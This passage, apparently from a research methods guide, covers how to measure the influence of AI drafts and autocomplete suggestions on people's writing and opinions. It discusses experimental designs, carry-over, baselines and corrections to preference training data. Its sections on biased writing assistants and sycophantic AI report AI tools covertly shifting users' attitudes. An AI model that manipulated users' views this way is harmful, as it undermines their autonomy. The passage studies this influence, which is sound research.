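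The similarity result is consistent with commitment, but it could also arise without it. At least three of the 5.6 ideas in the write-first group began without the model. If those three scored 0.43 and the others scored 0.90, like the ideas of people who had the model from the start, the average would be about 0.65. In that case, the model would have influenced the ideas written with its help equally in both groups. The score also combines a person's overlap with every idea the model gave them, so it rises with the number of ideas they requested. If the overlap with each idea is the same, eight model ideas give a score about 1.4 times as high as four.

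People who wrote first felt more ownership of their ideas than those who didn't (5.0 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale). Attachment may explain part of the difference, but they had also written more of the ideas themselves. To separate these explanations, a researcher could compare each person's first three ideas before and after they used the model, and compare only the remaining ideas between the groups.

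Research on numerical estimates further complicates the objection. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies comparing people who made an estimate before receiving advice with people who received the advice first. Those who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, and fewer of their estimates were close to it. For this kind of advice, a write-first experiment would overstate how much advice influences people who see it first.

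The effect of judging first depended on the quality of the advice. According to *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research, people who judged first were less influenced by bad advice and did not push back against reasonable advice. They were also more accurate than people who saw the advice first, though both groups did better than people who got no advice. Since the effect varies with quality, a single correction for commitment can't be right for every draft. Writing first may protect people from a poor draft and make them more willing to accept a sensible one.

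How far these results apply to drafts is uncertain. People may push away from numerical advice because they feel that repeating it adds nothing, but a draft is ready to send. Pushing away is therefore probably less common with drafts, which would make the original objection more likely to hold for text, though this needs testing.

### Measuring the effect of the order

A direct test randomly assigns people to write first or to see the draft first, and gives everyone the same draft. With a revise-alone group as well, the results might look like this for a 200-word draft:

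| Group | Own version | Final text | Expected without the draft | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write, then revise alone | 120 | 130 | – | – |
| Write, then see the draft | 120 | 160 | 130 | 30/70 = 0.43 |
| See the draft first | – | 176 | 120 | 56/80 = 0.70 |

The two values of λ have different baselines because only people who write first get a second pass. The versions people wrote on their own in the top two rows also serve as a no-draft control for the people in the bottom row, who never write without a draft. In this example, writing first lowers λ by 0.27. If people moved away from drafts as they do from numerical advice, the bottom value would be lower than the middle one.

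Both groups should also start editing from the same text. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, people wrote their own paragraph first but then edited the AI's, so anything they left alone stayed as the AI had written it. If they had edited their own paragraph, with the AI's beside it, their reluctance to make changes would have favoured their own words. If a write-first group edits its own text and a draft-first group edits the draft, the researcher might mistake the effect of the different starting texts for commitment. Giving both groups the draft to edit avoids this and is closer to how people ordinarily use drafts.

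Even then, people who write first have thought about the task for longer, and they may follow the draft less because they know better what they want to say. Another group could spend the same time thinking about their message without writing. If they also sent about 160 words, thinking would be enough to explain the lower λ. If they sent 176, like those who saw the draft straight away, the lower λ would have to come from the writing itself.

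These comparisons need more people than estimating λ within one group, because they rely on differences between people. With 100 people per group and the same spread of lengths as in the earlier examples, the 16-word difference between 160 and 176 has a standard error of about 7 words. Halving that error takes 400 people per group. The smaller experiment would show that the order probably matters, but not by how much.

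## Comparisons of the same person with and without drafts

Experiments that compare groups need many people because people differ greatly in how they write. Within-user comparisons remove the stable part of these differences. Suppose that people's usual message lengths have a standard deviation of 45 words, and that each person's messages vary around their own usual length with a standard deviation of 22. Together these give the overall standard deviation of 50 words used in the earlier examples, where the standard error was about 7 words with 100 people per group. If 100 people each write one message with a draft and one without, the standard error is about 3 words. Two separate groups would need roughly 500 people each to match that.

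Comparing people with themselves also helps when people choose for themselves whether to use AI. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, let 379 people choose between writing alone for $3 and writing with ChatGPT for a randomly set fee of $1.50 to $4.50. Each person then wrote one text in the mode they had chosen. Confident writers generally valued the AI's help less, so they were probably overrepresented among those who wrote alone, and comparing the two sets of texts would partly compare confident writers with hesitant ones. If everyone had written in both modes, that difference would cancel. (The random fee offers another way out, provided that the pay itself doesn't change how people write.)

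### Person, task and chance

For repeated texts by the same people, the working model needs a fuller account of P:

P = a + b + e

F = (1 − λ)P + λD

Here a is the person's usual value of the feature, b is the task's effect, which is the same for everyone, and e is an error term for everything else that varied on the day. λ can now differ between people, so Ruth's can be 0 while Omar's is 0.5.

A person's no-draft texts estimate a, and other people's no-draft texts on the same task estimate b. Suppose Omar usually writes 120 words without a draft, and he gets a harder question, on which people without a draft write 30 words more than usual. His expected P is 150 words. If he sees a 250-word draft and sends 200 words, his λ is 50/100, or 0.5. Without the task term, his λ would be 80/130, or 0.62, because the 30 extra words due to the harder question would be attributed to the draft.

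The model assumes that a harder question lengthens everyone's message by the same amount. If Omar knows a lot about knees and the question is about a knee, his extra words are counted in e.

### How much people vary without a draft

The length of a person's writing varies even between comparable tasks. To measure this variation, a researcher needs at least two no-draft texts per person. The researcher calculates the difference in length between each person's two texts, subtracts the average difference between the two tasks, and divides the standard deviation of the results by √2, because chance affects both texts.

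Suppose Omar writes 105 and 135 words without a draft, then sends 140 words after seeing a 200-word draft. His unaided average is 120, so he has moved 20 of the 80 words towards the draft, which gives a λ of 0.25. But his two unaided messages differ by 30 words, which implies a standard deviation of about 21 for a single message. A third unaided message would typically differ from the average of the first two by about 26 words, so chance alone could produce the 20-word rise. The same average rise across 100 people would have a standard error under 3 words and would be hard to attribute to chance.

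Even without drafts, experts can label the same text quite differently the second time. Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, asked specialists in medicine and in teaching to mark steps of reasoning, such as proposing a hypothesis, in texts by students. Without telling them, the researchers included 50 texts that the specialists had already marked. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two medical annotators who never received suggestions agreed with their own earlier work at 0.78 and 0.80, and the two in teaching at 0.72 and 0.70. In the same phase, the two annotators in each field agreed with each other at 0.66. The teaching specialists were only slightly more consistent with themselves than with each other, so if one of them changed a label after seeing a suggestion, a researcher could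 not assume that the suggestion caused the change.

### Estimating λ for one person

An average λ is enough for some purposes, but a system that adapts to each user needs individual values, and these are noisy. Omar's estimate has a standard error of about 0.3 (26 words divided by the 80 words between his baseline and the draft). If a hundred people's estimates are all this noisy, some will fall below 0 or above 1 by chance.

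Partial pooling moves each estimate towards the group mean, and moves the noisiest ones furthest. The weight on the person's own estimate is

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true λs across people and s is the standard error of this person's estimate. With τ = 0.2 and s = 0.3, w is 0.31. If the group mean is 0.3, someone with a raw estimate of 0.9 gets 0.48. With nine times as many texts, both with and without drafts, s falls to 0.1 and w rises to 0.8, so the same raw estimate becomes 0.78.

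The method reduces the typical error but gives poor estimates for unusual people when there is little data. Ruth ignores drafts, yet with s = 0.3 a raw estimate of 0 becomes 0.21. A system that relied on this number would correct her messages for an influence the drafts never had. Pooling also works poorly if the group is a mixture. If some people ignore drafts and others send them untouched, the mean describes neither kind of person. A plot of the raw estimates won't reveal such a mixture unless each person has contributed many texts. In this example, noise alone would nearly double the spread of the estimates, from 0.2 to 0.36.

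### Balancing the order of the conditions

If everyone writes first without a draft and then with one, the effects of practice and fatigue can be mistaken for the effect of the draft. Balanced ordering gives different people different orders, so that each condition appears in each position about equally often. A Latin square does this with only as many orders as there are conditions.

Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, studied 131 people from a university health system, including staff and patients. Each person wrote three argumentative texts of at least 250 words on different topics: one without AI, one with suggestions for the next sentence and one with suggestions for the next paragraph. The suggestions came from GPT-3, and writers could request up to five at a time.

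| People | First text | Second text | Third text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | No AI | Sentences | Paragraphs |
| 53 | Paragraphs | No AI | Sentences |
| 41 | Sentences | Paragraphs | No AI |

Compared with writing without AI, quality on a seven-point scale was 0.29 points lower with sentence suggestions and 0.18 points higher with paragraph suggestions. The statistical model had no term for the person. The averages are still sound because everyone wrote under all three conditions, but they don't show how much people differ in their response. The results also can't be used to estimate λ, because quality scores don't measure how close the final texts came to the suggestions. Length would have been a poor feature to use too, because the finish button appeared at 250 words and many people may have stopped there.

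The square balances the position of each condition but not which condition came before it. Unless it came first, a text with sentence suggestions always followed one without AI, and a text with paragraph suggestions always followed one with sentence suggestions. Dhillon and colleagues found that quality was 0.52 points higher after sentence suggestions than after no AI, and they suggest that people had learned from the simpler tool. But this compares texts with paragraph suggestions to texts with sentence suggestions, and the ordinary difference between those conditions was already 0.47 points, so the kind of suggestion could explain nearly all of the increase.

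They also report that quality fell when people lost their paragraph suggestions, which may indicate over-reliance. The Latin square allows a fairer test of this, comparing the 37 people who wrote their no-AI text first with the other 94, who wrote it straight after using paragraph suggestions. That comparison would still mix the effect of losing help with the effect of practice. Using all six possible orders would let each condition follow each of the others equally often.

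Later studies have kept the balanced order of conditions but have not always balanced which tasks get AI help. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), each person wrote an email without AI, a proposal with next-sentence suggestions and a cover letter with an AI coach, in an order set by a Latin square. Because nobody wrote an email with AI or a cover letter without it, the task term b cannot be separated from the effect of the assistance, however many people take part. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* used the same short story by O. Henry for both tasks and varied which task came with AI help, so the difference between the tasks could cancel.

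### Translators with and without machine output

*DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022), an older study of translation, combines three of the designs. The researchers hired 18 professional translators, three each for Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. After a warm-up, each translated the same 107 short English documents, some from scratch and others by editing the output of Google Translate or the open model mBART-50. Each translator followed a different, partly random sequence, arranged so that for each document in every language, one person translated from scratch, another edited Google's version and the third edited mBART-50's.

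The scratch translations are a no-draft condition, and the two systems' outputs are draft variants. Every translator worked on roughly 36 documents in each mode, but nobody translated the same document twice. A translator's P for a document therefore has to be estimated from a colleague's scratch translation of it, adjusted for how the two translators usually differ.

Sarti and colleagues, who studied effort, found that editing a draft was faster than translating from scratch in all six languages, with median gains of 32% to 119% for Google's output and 10% to 95% for mBART-50's. Their model of translation time has terms for the translator and the sentence. It lets the effect of a draft vary between sentences but not between translators, so it has no term corresponding to a personal λ.

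The released data could be used to estimate λ, since they include the source, the machine output, the final text, the translator, the mode and the order of work. For a feature such as length, a researcher could regress the difference between each document's two edited versions on the difference between its two machine outputs. The slope estimates λ. Both versions translate the same source, so the document's own effect on length cancels, which avoids the ambiguity of a slope estimated from an ordinary log. The researcher could then use the scratch translations to check whether the edited versions lie between the drafts and what translators write alone. The systems also differ in quality, so some of the changes in length would be repairs to omissions.

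One sentence translated into Dutch in *DivEMT* shows the kind of difference such an analysis would look for. The English says that inland waterways can be a good theme "to base a holiday around". The translator who started from scratch ended the sentence with the Dutch for "for a holiday" and used ten words. mBART-50's draft followed the English construction and used twelve. The translator who edited this draft replaced one ill-fitting verb and kept the other eleven words. Without the draft, this translator might have written a simpler sentence or might have written the longer one anyway. Finding out which is more likely would require many sentences by the same translators.

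The instructions may have raised λ, since they asked translators not to make a habit of deleting the machine output. The paper also counts unedited sentences as "errorless" (about 25% of Google's output in Dutch and Italian, and 3% in Ukrainian and Vietnamese), but translators may leave a sentence unedited even if they would never have written it themselves. The translation systems in *DivEMT* are now several generations old. *QE4PE* (2025), a later study of professional post-editing by a team that includes two of the same researchers, has also released its data, which would allow a similar analysis with newer drafts.

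### When an earlier draft affects later writing

Within-user comparisons depend on people writing their no-draft texts as if they had never seen the experiment's drafts. The main threat to the design is carry-over, where drafts that people saw earlier influence what they later write without one.

The annotation study by Schulz and colleagues followed people through several rounds. Three of the five medical annotators and two of the four in teaching received a model's suggestions in some rounds, while the rest, the control group, never did. The table shows how much more the annotators who received suggestions agreed with the model's predictions than the control group did.

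| Round | Medicine | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Before any suggestions | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| With suggestions (three rounds) | +0.07 to +0.14 | +0.08 to +0.14 |
| Suggestions removed | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Suggestions from personalised models | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Suggestions removed again | +0.04 | 0.00 |

When the suggestions stopped, their influence disappeared in teaching, but about half of it remained in medicine. Schulz and colleagues consider the bias negligible because people with suggestions agreed with the control group about as well as members of the control group agreed with each other. That standard is reasonable for building a shared set of labels, but in medicine, a no-draft condition run after the suggestions would have been a contaminated baseline. With only two or three people on each side, the difference between the fields could also be due to chance.

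*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) found much stronger carry-over in a larger sample. Participants decided whether images of tissue showed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most images but was wrong every time the cells were split 40 to 60 in one direction. In an experiment with 199 people, those with the AI misjudged 35% of these images, against 6% for those without it. After the AI was removed, the first group still misjudged 18%, against 5% for the others. The first group also leaned towards the AI's mistake on evenly split images, although the AI had never given advice on such images. This suggests that people had learned a rule, rather than only being slow to start paying attention again.

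Another experiment with 197 people tested the order. The table gives the error rates for the images that the AI always got wrong.

| Order | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

Averaging over the two orders, as is normal in a balanced design, gives 37% with the AI and 20% alone, a difference of 17 points. Using only the first halves gives a difference of 30 points. Since the AI was wrong on all these images, λ is 0.21 by the balanced comparison and 0.32 by the first halves. Balancing the orders spread the carry-over evenly between them but did not remove it. Working alone first kept the AI from influencing the baseline but did not protect participants from its influence afterwards, so these results show no sign of the commitment that people may develop to a text they have just written.

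Participants could check these images by eye, and about 81% of them noticed that the AI made mistakes. Drafts rarely contain such obvious errors, which might make their influence harder to overcome. Prose also gives people more opportunity to return to old habits, so the size of the carry-over from drafts needs to be measured separately.

Carry-over can also lower effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension with an AI for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access to it. They then did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that, after the AI was removed, participants with less education did modestly better on questions about a task they had just completed with it. The effect for those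 with more education was small and not statistically significant.

The estimate of λ can be too low or too high, depending on whether the person's unaided messages have become longer or shorter. Omar, whose true λ is 0.5, sends 160 words when given a 200-word draft. If earlier long drafts have lengthened his unaided message from 120 words to 140, the estimate falls to 20/60, or 0.33. If losing the AI has made him give up at 100 words, the estimate rises to 60/100, or 0.6.

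### Keeping the baseline clean

The simplest remedy is to put all the no-draft tasks first. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) shows why an early baseline is useful. Students who did well with AI support also tended to do well just after losing it, but the researchers could not tell whether these students had learned something or were already better writers. A text written unaided before the support began would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

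If the no-draft tasks always come first, however, people are more practiced and more tired by the time they get drafts. The comparison therefore needs a group that works without drafts throughout, like the revise-alone group in a write-first experiment. In the first of the two experiments by Vicente and Matute described above, such a group's error rate only fell from 6% to 5%, so practice cannot account for much.

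A gap between sessions gives carry-over time to fade, but it is unclear how long the gap should be. Vicente and Matute continued immediately after removing the AI, and Dhillon and colleagues collected their texts in brief, one-time sessions, so neither tested a gap. Participants could also use other AI tools during a week's gap. Researchers who rely on a gap should check that carry-over has faded by comparing the unaided texts people write afterwards with those of people who have not yet seen a draft.

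Analysing only each person's first task avoids carry-over from the experiment. But it turns the study back into a comparison between groups, which loses most of the precision that justified repeated tasks. In the example at the start of this section, the standard error would rise from 3 words back to 7.

In a useful compromise, everyone writes one text unaided, and then a random half get a draft for the second. Comparing the two groups' changes gives a standard error of about 4.5 words with 100 people in each, and no one sees a draft before writing an unaided text. Researchers should choose the main analysis before they see the results. It is risky to test for carry-over first and use all the texts if none is found, because that test compares different people and can easily miss an effect large enough to matter.

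### Past writing as a baseline

The easiest baseline to obtain is what people wrote before the experiment, such as the messages in their sent folders. A hundred old messages give a far better estimate of how long a person's messages usually are than two experimental tasks do, and the experiment's drafts cannot have influenced them.

However, the old messages were written in response to other questions, so they provide an estimate of a but not b. This is why Omar's λ came out at 0.62 instead of 0.5 when he faced a harder question. A small no-draft control on the new tasks can provide an estimate of b. If the drafting tool learns from the same folder, its drafts will resemble what the person usually writes, and the distance between D and P may become too small to measure λ well.

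Old messages may also have begun as AI drafts. Suppose that for the past year Omar has edited 200-word drafts down to 160 words. The messages in his folder now average 160 words, so when he sends another 160-word message, his estimated λ is 0. The more consistently drafts have influenced someone, the more that person will look like Ruth.

This is already a problem for scientific writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction and discusses the traces that language models have left in scientific vocabulary. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) finds that texts from after the arrival of language models carry weaker signs of the writer's native language than earlier texts. Those signs weakened even more when a model rewrote the abstracts. The researchers regard the effect of this rewriting as an upper bound on the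 effect of current practice, since many writers use the tools selectively or not at all. They add that familiarity with AI text may also be changing how people write without it, which records of tool use would not show.

Texts from before ChatGPT avoid most of this, but by late 2026 they are about four years old, and people's jobs and habits change. A researcher can check any archive by asking a random sample of its owners to write a new text without AI. If the messages in Omar's folder average 160 words and his new message on a comparable task has 120, that one message is too little evidence, but the same gap across 50 people would rule the archive out as a measure of P. The new texts must be unaided, which takes some effort to ensure. Dhillon and colleagues spent more than 100 hours on video calls with their participants, who kept their cameras on and shared their screens while they wrote.

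## Measuring preferences outside the edited text

Omar would have sent 120 words unaided, but he saw a 200-word draft and sent 160. He may have stopped cutting because it was tedious, learned from the draft something his reader needed to know, or found from reading it that he likes fuller messages. The text would be the same in each case, so researchers have to measure something else. They can ask him what he prefers, have him write a new message without help, or have him choose between his own version and the assisted one without telling him which is which.

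| Why Omar sent 160 words | Length he says he prefers | New message without a draft | Choice between 120-word and 160-word versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting was tedious | About 120 | About 120 | 120 |
| The draft contained useful information | About 120 in general | Longer only if the same information matters | 160 |
| He came to like fuller messages | About 160 | Longer, if he has the energy | 160 |

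Choosing between a long and a short text removes effort as a factor, because picking either one takes the same work. But it can't show whether Omar prefers the longer version for its useful information or because his taste has changed, since he would pick it in both cases. Having him write a new message on another subject can separate these explanations, because a fact about one reader's knee would be irrelevant there. However, Omar has to type that message himself, and someone who now likes 160 words may still tire at 120. If his unaided messages stay the same length, that is therefore only weak evidence that his preference hasn't changed.

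### Attitudes after biased suggestions

Researchers usually measure opinions by asking people to state them on a scale. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, used this method in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, extending the 2023 experiment with opposed assistants. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the procedure in detail.

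In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. Some wrote alone. Others could press tab to accept suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, slanted in favour of testing. The rest read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions. Afterwards everyone reported their own attitude to testing, with questions on unrelated topics mixed in to hide the study's purpose. On a five-point scale, people who had the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

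If the suggestions supported a rating of 5, a half-point shift toward 5 is a quarter of the distance for people who would otherwise have averaged 3, and half the distance for people who would have averaged 4.

The other experiment randomly assigned 1,097 people to write about the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms or voting rights for felons. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned liberal on the death penalty and modified organisms and conservative on the other two topics, so a general drift to the left or right cannot explain the results. Compared with their attitudes weeks earlier, people who saw the suggestions moved towards the AI's position, while the control group did not.

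Accounts differ on which experiment measured attitudes beforehand. The press release *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026) mentions surveys before and after for the research as a whole. Dolan's more detailed account, which is probably right, mentions the earlier survey only for the four-topic experiment. If so, the half-point difference for standardised testing is between groups, and only the four-topic experiment tracked changes in individuals.

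The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Dolan reports that most denied the assistant had influenced their thinking.

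Warnings have also failed in other studies. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss real personal conflicts with an AI system. A warning that the system might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but did not reliably reduce the system's effect on how right they felt. Röttger and colleagues made some of 669 writers acknowledge a notice about how AI tends to change their writing, such as by making their political opinions seem more extreme. The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own. Researchers therefore can't use people's trust in the tool, or their knowledge of its slant, to judge how much a draft influenced them.

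### Reading arguments and writing with them

Comparing people who read the list of arguments with people who wrote alone measures the effect of the arguments themselves, and comparing people who had suggestions with people who read the list measures what the writing tool adds. If the arguments mattered only as information, and the list and suggestion groups took in the same ones, their attitudes should have shifted equally.

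Reading alone can change attitudes. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes closer to its stance than those who saw none did. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of the tool's extra influence to people putting the biased views into their own writing. That is plausible, but the effect of a summary's position suggests another explanation. People may skim a list, whereas a suggestion at the cursor interrupts them mid-sentence and continues what they were saying. They also saw the list before writing and the suggestions while writing.

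A closer control would show people the same kind of suggestions at the same moments but disable the tab key so they couldn't accept them. If their attitudes shifted as much as those of people who could accept the text, accepting it would add nothing to the shift.

### People who accept nothing

About 30% of the people who received suggestions in the testing experiment accepted none of them, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci says in the same article that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could also mean that the average shift remained when the researchers counted these people. If the average shift was 0.45 points and the 30% had not moved at all, the other 70% would have moved by an average of 0.64 points.

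People who refuse every suggestion probably disagreed with the AI more often to begin with, so comparing them with everyone who wrote alone would tend to understate their shift toward the AI's position. The attitudes measured weeks beforehand allow a better comparison, with people in the control group who started with similar views.

If people who accept no suggestions still shift in attitude, their texts can't substitute for a no-draft control. Suppose that people who write alone average 3.0 on the attitude scale, and that both those who refuse all suggestions and those who accept some would also have averaged 3.0 without them. With suggestions, the refusers average 3.3 and the accepters 3.6. A developer who uses the refusers as a baseline will estimate the influence on the accepters at 0.3 points, when it is actually 0.6. The developer can't detect this error in the edit log, because the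 refusers typed every word themselves.

Measures of similarity between the draft and the final text have a related weakness, because paraphrasing lowers the overlap in wording but can leave a borrowed idea intact. In a follow-up study in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, writers saw live indicators of how closely their text resembled the AI's and used them to decide when to paraphrase.

### Whether to ask beforehand

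Measuring attitudes in advance makes the estimate more precise. Suppose attitudes have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8. With 200 people per group, the difference between the groups' average final attitudes has a standard error of 0.12, while the difference between their average changes in attitude has a standard error of about 0.08. Comparing final attitudes alone would require 500 people per group to reach the same precision.

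But stating a view beforehand, like writing first, may commit people to it. The question may also reveal what the study is about and lead people to answer as they think the researchers want. Asking weeks earlier, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did, reduces both risks. Attitudes in their control group stayed stable, which suggests that the early survey did not change people's views by itself, though it could still have made them more resistant to the suggestions.

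Without an earlier survey, researchers can still use a randomised control group to estimate the average effect, but they can't measure how much each person changed. Asking people afterwards what they used to think is unreliable, because someone who moved from 3 to 4 on a rating scale may remember having always been at 4. If people's memories shift as far as their attitudes, the recalled change is zero however strong the influence was.

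To measure how an early survey affects the results, researchers can give it to only a random half of each group, a setup psychologists call a Solomon four-group design. If the suggestions shift attitudes by 0.5 points among people who weren't surveyed beforehand and by 0.4 among those who were, the early survey reduced the suggestions' effect by 0.1 points. That difference is hard to estimate precisely, so the design needs large groups.

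### Choosing between finished texts

When writers in Röttger and colleagues' study chose between their own paragraph and the AI's, they strictly preferred their own in only 16% of cases. But they chose right after writing one and editing the other, so they could tell which was which. Pride could have biased them toward their own paragraph, and a belief that AI writes better could have biased them toward the AI's.

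Hiding the labels doesn't work while people still remember what they wrote. Researchers could wait several weeks, present the two versions in random order, and ask people to guess which one they wrote unaided. If the guesses are no better than chance, their choice between the versions was effectively blind. Some people will recognise their own style however long the wait, and the guesses help estimate how common this is.

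The question should also be about texts rather than ways of working. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* asked 81 people how they would like to write in future when personal style matters. Of these, 58 chose to edit AI text, 20 to write without AI, and 3 to use AI text unedited. The 58 may like the texts that editing produces or may like saving time.

Even a blind choice between two texts can reflect any difference between them. Röttger and colleagues tried to make AI paragraphs less politically extreme. They generated several and used models trained on readers' ratings to select the one predicted to best match the writer's stance. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers also preferred the AI paragraph less often (48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%). The selected paragraphs made writers seem less clear and less confident than the usual AI ones did, and writers had said they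 welcomed sounding clearer. So a writer who picks the more extreme paragraph may prefer its clarity rather than its stance. To learn what stance someone prefers, researchers need to offer versions that differ only in stance.

### When choices only seem to change preferences

People may also come to like a sentence because they accepted it. Psychologists have studied this idea since the 1950s by having people rate or rank some items, choose between two they had placed close together, and then rate or rank all the items again. The chosen item typically rises and the rejected one falls. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having rejected something one likes, which people relieve by adjusting their preferences.

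Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), showed that this "spreading" can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose everyone rates items A and B equally, but the ratings are imprecise, and half of the people really like A one point more while the other half like B one point more. Each person chooses the item they really prefer. When they rate the items again, the chosen item averages a point higher than the rejected one, because the choice revealed which item each person already preferred.

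Their remedy is a control group that makes the choice after the second ranking. Any spreading in this group must come from what the choice reveals, since its members do both rankings before they choose. In the first study, 80 students ranked 15 art prints and chose between the ones they had ranked 7th and 9th. The gap between the chosen and rejected prints widened by 2.20 places among students who chose between the rankings and by 1.75 among those who chose afterwards. In a second study, 100 students expected to receive the print they chose, and the gap widened by 1.94 and 0.94 places respectively (p = 0.06).

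Most of the spreading in the first study was therefore an artefact, but neither study rules out a real effect, because the standard error of the difference was about 0.7 places in the first and 0.5 in the second. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) combined four studies that dealt with the problem and found a small effect (d = 0.26), compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis. In one of the four, people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations but had seen only nonsense letters, for two milliseconds. Afterwards, they still gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, although such choices could not reveal any preference.

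Alós-Ferrer and Shi argue in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, although part of the result can be recovered. The spreading in the control groups does not depend on the proof.

The same artefact can appear when researchers compare people who accept a suggestion with people who reject it. Suppose everyone in a group rates a claim at 3.0, but half have a true rating of 3.4 and accept a suggestion that makes the claim, while the other half have a true rating of 2.6 and reject it. A second rating taken after the suggestion could reveal this existing difference and make it look like an effect of the suggestion. In studies of drafts, researchers can control for this by asking for the second rating before showing the suggestion.

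| Order | Second rating, people who accept | Second rating, people who reject |
|---|---|---|
| Rate, rate again, see the suggestion | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Rate, see the suggestion, rate again | 3.6 | 2.7 |

Compared with the top row, the suggestion moved both groups towards the claim, raising ratings by 0.2 among people who accepted the suggestion and by 0.1 among those who rejected it. The bottom row alone makes it look as though accepting the suggestion raised ratings by 0.6 and rejecting it lowered them by 0.3.

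Comparing everyone by the draft they were assigned avoids the artefact without this control, as long as few people drop out. Chen and Risen point out the danger of dropout in experiments that ask people to write essays against their own views. If a quarter refuse, those who remain probably opposed the assigned view less strongly to begin with. An experiment would have the same problem if people abandoned an assistant they disagreed with.

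### At once or after a delay

Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, and their experiments do not show why attitudes shifted. Williams-Ceci suggests in Dolan's article that people may have adjusted their attitudes to match what they had written, inferred their attitudes from it, or just had the AI's arguments fresh in mind. If the arguments were just fresh in mind, the shift should fade as people forget them, so measuring again after two weeks would help to distinguish this from a more lasting change. Fading would not prove that the new attitude was never genuine, because people also forget good reasons. Different people should answer at each time, since answering immediately may commit them to the same answer later.

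Older studies of choice give little guidance on how long to wait. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one in which the spreading of ratings for books stayed constant for 30 minutes. Another, on jobs, found no spreading immediately, a reversal after 4 minutes, the usual spreading after 15 and none after 90. Long delays also weaken Chen and Risen's control. Izuma and Murayama make this criticism of a three-year study, because its control choices came three years after the others and may have matched people's preferences more closely or less closely than those did. Randomly assigning drafts avoids this problem because the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's choices.

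To test whether a draft's influence lasts, researchers can randomly assign people a 100-word or a 200-word draft to edit, then have everyone write a new message without a draft a week later. If the two groups' average lengths differ by 25 words in the edited messages and by 5 in the later ones, a fifth of the influence has persisted. In a within-user comparison, this remaining difference would be unwanted carry-over, but here it is what researchers want to measure. It might reflect a habit rather than a preference, and a blind choice between a long and a short version could help settle which.

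The closest evidence comes from studies of judgements rather than prose. Glickman and Sharot, for example, found that people's first answers drifted within one experiment, but this does not show how much of the drift would remain a week later.

### Does the new preference count as the person's own?

Even if the shift lasts and people stand by it in a blind choice, there is still disagreement about whether a preference they formed on reading a draft should count as their own.

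One argument for counting draft-induced preferences is that people often find out what they think by reading someone else's attempt. People rarely object when an editor or a book has this effect, and many writers in Röttger's study preferred the AI's paragraph because it expressed their opinion better than their own did. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), even people who relied heavily on AI drafts and made only small changes reported feeling ownership and satisfaction.

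One objection is that people can feel this way about a view someone else chose for them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues decided in advance which way the suggestions would lean, and most participants denied being influenced. Mor Naaman, the study's senior author, told Science News that this is "the subtlest of manipulations". He writes down his own thoughts before using AI so that he knows the original idea is his. The writers in Röttger's study also approved texts that made their political stance seem more extreme, although on average they rated the acceptability of this at only 35 out of 100.

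Telling people about the influence does not resolve the disagreement. Participants who learned of the bias after writing kept their new attitudes, but not necessarily because they endorsed them. People who don't believe that a tool influenced them have no reason to reconsider.

A more informative test would be to have one group work with draft A and another with draft B, then show everyone both drafts and ask which they prefer. If 80% of each group choose A, the preference does not depend on which draft they saw first, and there is a good case for treating it as their own. If 70% of each group choose the draft they started with, many of them would probably have preferred the other one had they seen it first. Their approval may be sincere, but a developer should not take it as evidence that the draft was right, because the other draft would have been approved just as often.

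## Correcting preference data for the draft's influence

A developer who trains a model on edited drafts can use an estimate of draft influence to correct the training data. The corrections below aim to recover the prior preference, P. How much correction the data need depends on how the developer turns an edit into a training example.

### Four ways to learn from an edit

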